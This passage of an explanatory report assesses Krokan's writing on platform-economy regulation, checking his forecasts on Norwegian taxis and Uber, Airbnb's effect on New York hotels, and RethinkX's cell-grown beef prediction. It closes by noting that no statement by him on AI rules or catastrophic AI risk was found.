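The chapter ends by asking whether we should protect the past from the future or the future from the past. Krokan does not answer, but he predicts conflict either way. The question is loaded, because few people want to side with the past and a rule that protects tenants or drivers does not necessarily defend old technology. He also writes that authorities all over the world are struggling to understand the platform economy, which suggests he thought they were behind, but he does not tell them what to do.

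Krokan expects old rules to give way and accepts that some new ones have good reasons, but he puts most of his hope in people and organisations adapting. He argues for neither lighter rules nor new ones. In a 2021 chapter, he and his colleagues ask whether new technology may be the most important solution to problems such as climate change and social instability, but say they cannot answer this. In the foreword to the same book, edited by Rolstadås and colleagues, Torbjørn Digernes, then president of NTVA, calls for regulating the use of technology to avoid its negative effects. He adds that what to forbid is partly a question of values. The foreword is not evidence of Krokan's own opinion.

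### Three forecasts

The taxi forecast is Krokan's own. He took the other two, about hotels and beef, from others.

He was partly right about taxis, and sooner than he expected. On 1 November 2020 a reform removed the general limit on the number of licences and the duty to belong to a dispatch centre. Taxis still needed a licence, and a later government moved to tighten the rules again. The taxi trade survived, and the apps became part of it. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *10 years of platform work in Norway. What now?*, Uber arrived in 2014 as the country's first platform company, and taxis from Uber and its competitor Bolt are now common in the biggest cities.

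Low transaction costs do not fully explain the change, because Uber's growth in Norway also depended on the law. In 2017 Uber suspended its Norwegian service with unlicensed drivers because it broke the existing rules. That year the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway follows the rules of the European single market, argued that the limits on licences were illegal. Uber expanded again after the reform.

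The hotel figures come from an estimate that Krokan does not name. According to this estimate, New York hotels lost $450 million to Airbnb in 2015, plus $100 million in their restaurants, and would lose more than $5 billion a year from 2018. A rough calculation shows that such an elevenfold increase in three years was unlikely. In 2018 New York had about 115,000 hotel rooms, which were about 87% full at around $260 a night and earned some $9.5 billion that year. If the forecast had been right, the hotels would have earned at least $14.5 billion without Airbnb. To earn that much, they would have had to charge about $345 a night even with every room always full. The $5 billion may have been a total for several years, or may have included losses outside the hotels.

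Nobody can say exactly how much the hotels lost, because nobody knows how many Airbnb guests would otherwise have paid for a hotel, stayed with friends or not come at all. But an industry whose hotels are 87% full is not dying. In September 2023 New York began to enforce much stricter rules on lets of less than 30 days, which require hosts to register with the city and be at home during the stay. Most short-term listings disappeared, so city politicians did more to limit Airbnb than the hotels had done by cutting prices.

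Besides RethinkX's price forecast for meat grown from stem cells, Krokan and colleagues cite its prediction that new production methods will supply 70% of the beef people eat in 2030. According to RethinkX, the number of cows in the United States could halve, and most traditional farming would go bankrupt. It based the forecast on the cost of scaling up existing technology, outside conditions and how consumers would react to much lower prices. Krokan and colleagues write that a cow turns only 4% of the resources it consumes into meat, while the new methods would convert 40–80%.

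At the end of 2026 nearly all beef still comes from cattle, and the forecast will almost certainly fail. A few countries allow the sale of meat grown from cells, but the amounts are tiny and the prices high. The American herd has shrunk by roughly a tenth since 2019, mainly because of drought. In the chapter, Krokan and colleagues write that Impossible Foods already made burgers in the new way, but its burger is mostly plant protein, flavoured with a protein from modified yeast. They also point to insulin, which factories already make without animals. But a patient needs very little insulin and will pay a high price per gram, whereas beef has to be cheap by the kilo.

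Politics has also mattered more than Krokan and colleagues predicted in the chapter, since Italy, Florida and Alabama have banned the sale of meat grown from cells. Although they were generally cautious about timing, they repeated RethinkX's dates and percentages without questioning them.

### Rules for AI and catastrophic risk

No statement by Krokan was found on the EU's AI Act, the Norwegian law to apply it, a pause in AI development, or catastrophic AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm or human extinction). The government was still drafting the Norwegian law in March 2025, according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). Krokan's views on taxis and holiday flats do not indicate what he thinks about any of these subjects.
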